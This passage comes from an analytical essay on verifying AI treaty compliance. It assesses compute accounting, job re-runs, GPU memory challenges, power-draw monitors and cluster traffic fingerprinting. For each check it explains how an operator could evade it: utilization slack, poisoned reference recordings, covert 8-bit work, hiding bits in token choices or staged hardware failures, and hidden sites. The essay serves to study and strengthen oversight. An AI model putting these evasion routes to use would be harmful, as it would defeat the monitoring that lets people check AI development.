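Attestation and audits mostly address the first two. A narrower claim, such as "this answer came from model A", may need only the first. The four claims an agreement would have to test also need completeness, because each is a claim that something didn't happen.

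Strong evidence on three of these points can't make up for weak evidence on the fourth. If a verifier has a 99% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden data center, someone who wants to cheat will rationally choose to build one and have a 90% chance of going undetected.

### What one percent of a data center can do

Gloria Z considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of that capacity, the hidden work runs at

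`0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second`

and reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in

`10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days`

Real training programs rarely use a chip's full speed. At 40% of that speed, the run would take 290 days, so a verifier who could limit hidden work to 1% would have months to notice a banned training run at this site.

Research experiments are much smaller. An experiment of 10²¹ FLOP, the size in Barnett's estimate, would take the same hidden chips less than three hours at full speed. It would use about 0.004% of the site's monthly computing capacity, so the verifier would need accounts accurate to that level to detect it.

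Research agents may need even less compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes a rate of 2,000 tokens per GPU per second for a large cluster. At that rate, an agent could write a million tokens of plans and code in about eight minutes of GPU time, and the 100 hidden GPUs could complete about 17,000 such sessions a day. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two FLOP per parameter per token. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, one session would therefore take 2×10¹⁷ FLOP, ignoring the compute needed to read its context. Five million sessions would fit under the limit for one training run.

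### What the outside checks need

Several checks could reveal work that the operator's records omit. Most of them compare what the verifier can measure with what the operator has already declared, so they are useless if the operator can write its declaration afterwards.

| Check | What must exist beforehand | What would suggest hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | A list of all chips, and a log of each job's chips and hours | Too many unexplained chip-hours |
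| Re-running declared jobs | Digests of each job's inputs, outputs, weights, code and settings, with the data in storage | A job that gives a different result or needs less time than declared |
| Memory challenges | A list of chips and their normal speeds, with random data from the verifier or the digest of a declared model | A wrong or late answer |
| Power measurements | A declared schedule, and for some methods reference recordings of the declared work | Energy use or a pattern that the declared work doesn't explain |
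| Traffic fingerprinting | Digests of everything that enters and leaves, with the data in storage | Traffic that no declared job would produce |

### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting starts with everything the chips could have done and subtracts what the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data center that keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets the verifier check the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives the usual formula for the amount of computing:

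`FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips`

Utilization, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves, is the hardest of these to check. Suppose an operator declares that 10,000 chips were busy for a month at 40% utilization. The log shows no idle hours, but if better code could have done the same work at 45%, the operator could have finished early and used the remaining 800,000 chip-hours for about 1.3×10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work. Estimating the best achievable utilization for a given job is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

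The accounts also have to cover every place where the work might run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes audits of cloud providers' allocation logs and bills. It also suggests that providers share information, since a customer could split its work among several of them. Under a research agreement, the provider may itself be the suspect, so its bills would be weak evidence without some of the physical checks below.

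### Re-running declared jobs

To check whether declared jobs are real, the verifier can pick some at random and run them again. As with a random sample of sessions, if 0.1% of the records are false, about 3,000 checks will probably find a false one, however many records there are.

Random checks select from recorded jobs, so they can't find a job that has no record. Re-running the declared jobs can help show that the records are complete, but only by confirming that those jobs needed the hours the operator assigned to them. Even then, an operator could declare a slow program, secretly run a faster one that gives the same answers, and use the saved time for unrecorded work.

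The result of a re-run also has to match the original closely enough to be evidence. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, inference in many systems is already repeatable to the last bit under identical conditions, including the number of requests processed together, so the operator has to log those conditions. Baker and colleagues leave open how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. A more practical obstacle, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order", is that the re-runs need a data center both sides trust with their secrets.

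### Memory challenges

If an operator says that a chip is idle, the verifier can test this by filling the chip's memory with random data and then asking, at an unpredictable moment, for a hash that depends on all of it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a much slower connection, and the answer comes late. Gloria Z suggests a similar challenge to check that a declared model's weights are in a GPU's memory.

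*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) combines a memory test with three kinds of timed puzzle. One makes the GPU search for an input whose hash falls below a target, which keeps many of its cores busy. Another requires a long series of steps that the GPU can't do in parallel. The third has it multiply large matrices, the operation that dominates AI work. A verifier sends new puzzles at intervals and averages the response times. A GPU that is secretly doing other work should respond more slowly.

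The researchers ran their puzzles alongside realistic work such as language model inference and found meaningful patterns of use in the delays. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs, and say that the hash puzzles considerably increase power use and heat. The memory test has to fill nearly all of the memory. If it leaves 16 GB free on an 80 GB GPU, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model still fit. Filling all of the memory would interrupt the permitted work, so this check seems best suited to chips that are supposed to be idle.

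### Measuring power

A power meter on the supply cable doesn't depend on the operator's software, and every operation uses some energy. But the operator can change how much energy each one uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on an NVIDIA A100 in which an operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the values being multiplied.

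Even if the verifier confirms that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation can use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The verifier has to allow for the higher figure, so an operator who achieves the lower one has 1.09 picojoules per operation left for hidden work. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the operator can run about two for each declared operation, as long as the chip has time.

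In the worst case, the hidden work could amount to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format, exceeding 100% because 8-bit operations run faster. That bound assumes several extremes at once, which may be impossible in practice. But the researchers built schedules that hid as much as 41% while using the same energy as an honest run.

They could reduce the bound to 5.9%, but only by assuming that the verifier re-runs the declared work and knows the chip's clock speed, and that the hidden work resembles one of two workloads they had measured. Nobody has a deployable way to read the clock speed without trusting the operator. The researchers also give no bound for a whole data center. Even 5.9% is almost six times the share in Gloria Z's example.

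Power is more useful for telling what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns of the declared work, inference and idling, and flagged anything different. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

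The monitor depends on clean reference recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed the best-hidden training run completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The verifier therefore has to make sure that no training takes place during the recording. The test used a small model with 168 million parameters, and the attempts at evasion weren't adapted to the monitor. The monitor would probably also miss a research agent designing a banned experiment, because the agent generates tokens just as one doing permitted work does.

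A meter for a whole building is easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rise and fall in power, about once a second, as thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false alarm rate. An operator could hide training in most five-minute periods by varying the work in each step, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the compute needed for training to about two to four times the usual amount.

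These results are encouraging for large runs, though nobody has repeated them at a real data center. The meter detects a regular cycle in power use, which other programs can also produce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. An experiment on eight chips would barely register at a building's meter.

### Fingerprinting traffic

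An operator gains little from hidden work unless the results leave the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes hashing traffic in a gateway on every link between a cluster and the outside world. Optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. The gateway would also overwrite unused parts of network messages and release the messages on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide information in those parts or in the timing.

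To check a digest, the verifier has a secure facility rerun the declared job and compare the traffic. If the operator copies out a secretly trained model, some of the traffic won't match any declared job.

An operator could still hide information in a model's answers by choosing among words that are almost equally likely. The researchers estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could pass through the checks undetected. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could therefore leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. The researchers expect exactly repeatable inference to prevent most of this leakage.

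Research results can be far smaller than a model. The ranking of twelve new optimizers that the operator's researchers wanted would take only 29 bits to send, because there are about 479 million possible rankings. According to the paper, an operator could convey up to 13 bits each time it pretended that a hardware failure had cut off an answer at a chosen token. Three fake failures would be enough, and a cluster that size would normally have about 96 real ones a day. The paper acknowledges that secret computing with very small outputs needs other checks. It doesn't test the gateway on real hardware, and the gateway works only if inspectors can rule out every other connection, including hidden radio links.

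Scher and Thiergart would also limit the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can communicate quickly with each other, but their outside connections can carry only text, not the data that large training runs exchange. This would make it hard to combine thousands of chips, but 128 chips running at full speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days on their own. Under the draft treaty the groups would have to be smaller, but small experiments would still fit inside them.

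### What could be built, and at what scale

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They are fairly optimistic, having found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect operators to be able to get around the chip-based and external devices until much more research and testing is done. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues similarly proposes recording each cluster's traffic and checking it in a neutral data center.

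*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. Because this processor would monitor the chip itself, an operator couldn't avoid it by starting a second virtual machine. A group of such chips could show that none of them had ever helped train a model above a given size. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version of this hardware in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. The cases would have to withstand tampering by a government that has the chips.

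Scher and Thiergart also think many agreements could be verifiable soon if governments gave inspectors enough access, since access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But they assume the cheater may be a state, and in that case they doubt that measurements such as power use can reliably classify what chips are doing. In 2026, Gloria Z listed completeness among the problems with "no settled design".

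Undeclared sites are a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would draw about 10 megawatts. The electricity company would notice that load, but it isn't unusual enough to identify the site as an AI data center. The owner could also generate its own power and disconnect the training network from the internet. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for buildings. This seems better, but it depends on a good initial count of existing chips.

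Much of the disagreement is about scale. Baker and colleagues limit their conclusions to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even the draft treaty's cap on training, 10²⁴ FLOP, is somewhat below that range, since it takes fewer than 1,000 chips for one month at 40% utilization. Their optimism is reasonable for the largest training runs, but it does little to support a ban on small experiments or on research by agents. They say that small deployments could hide within the sensors' margins of error, and think that only chip features and network taps might catch them.

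Some small experiments would escape these checks even if every device worked, because the draft treaty exempts sets of up to 16 H100s from monitoring. To find prohibited research on those chips, a verifier would need whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider these the quickest verification methods to set up, but doubt that they would work well against small deployments, which only a few people need to know about.
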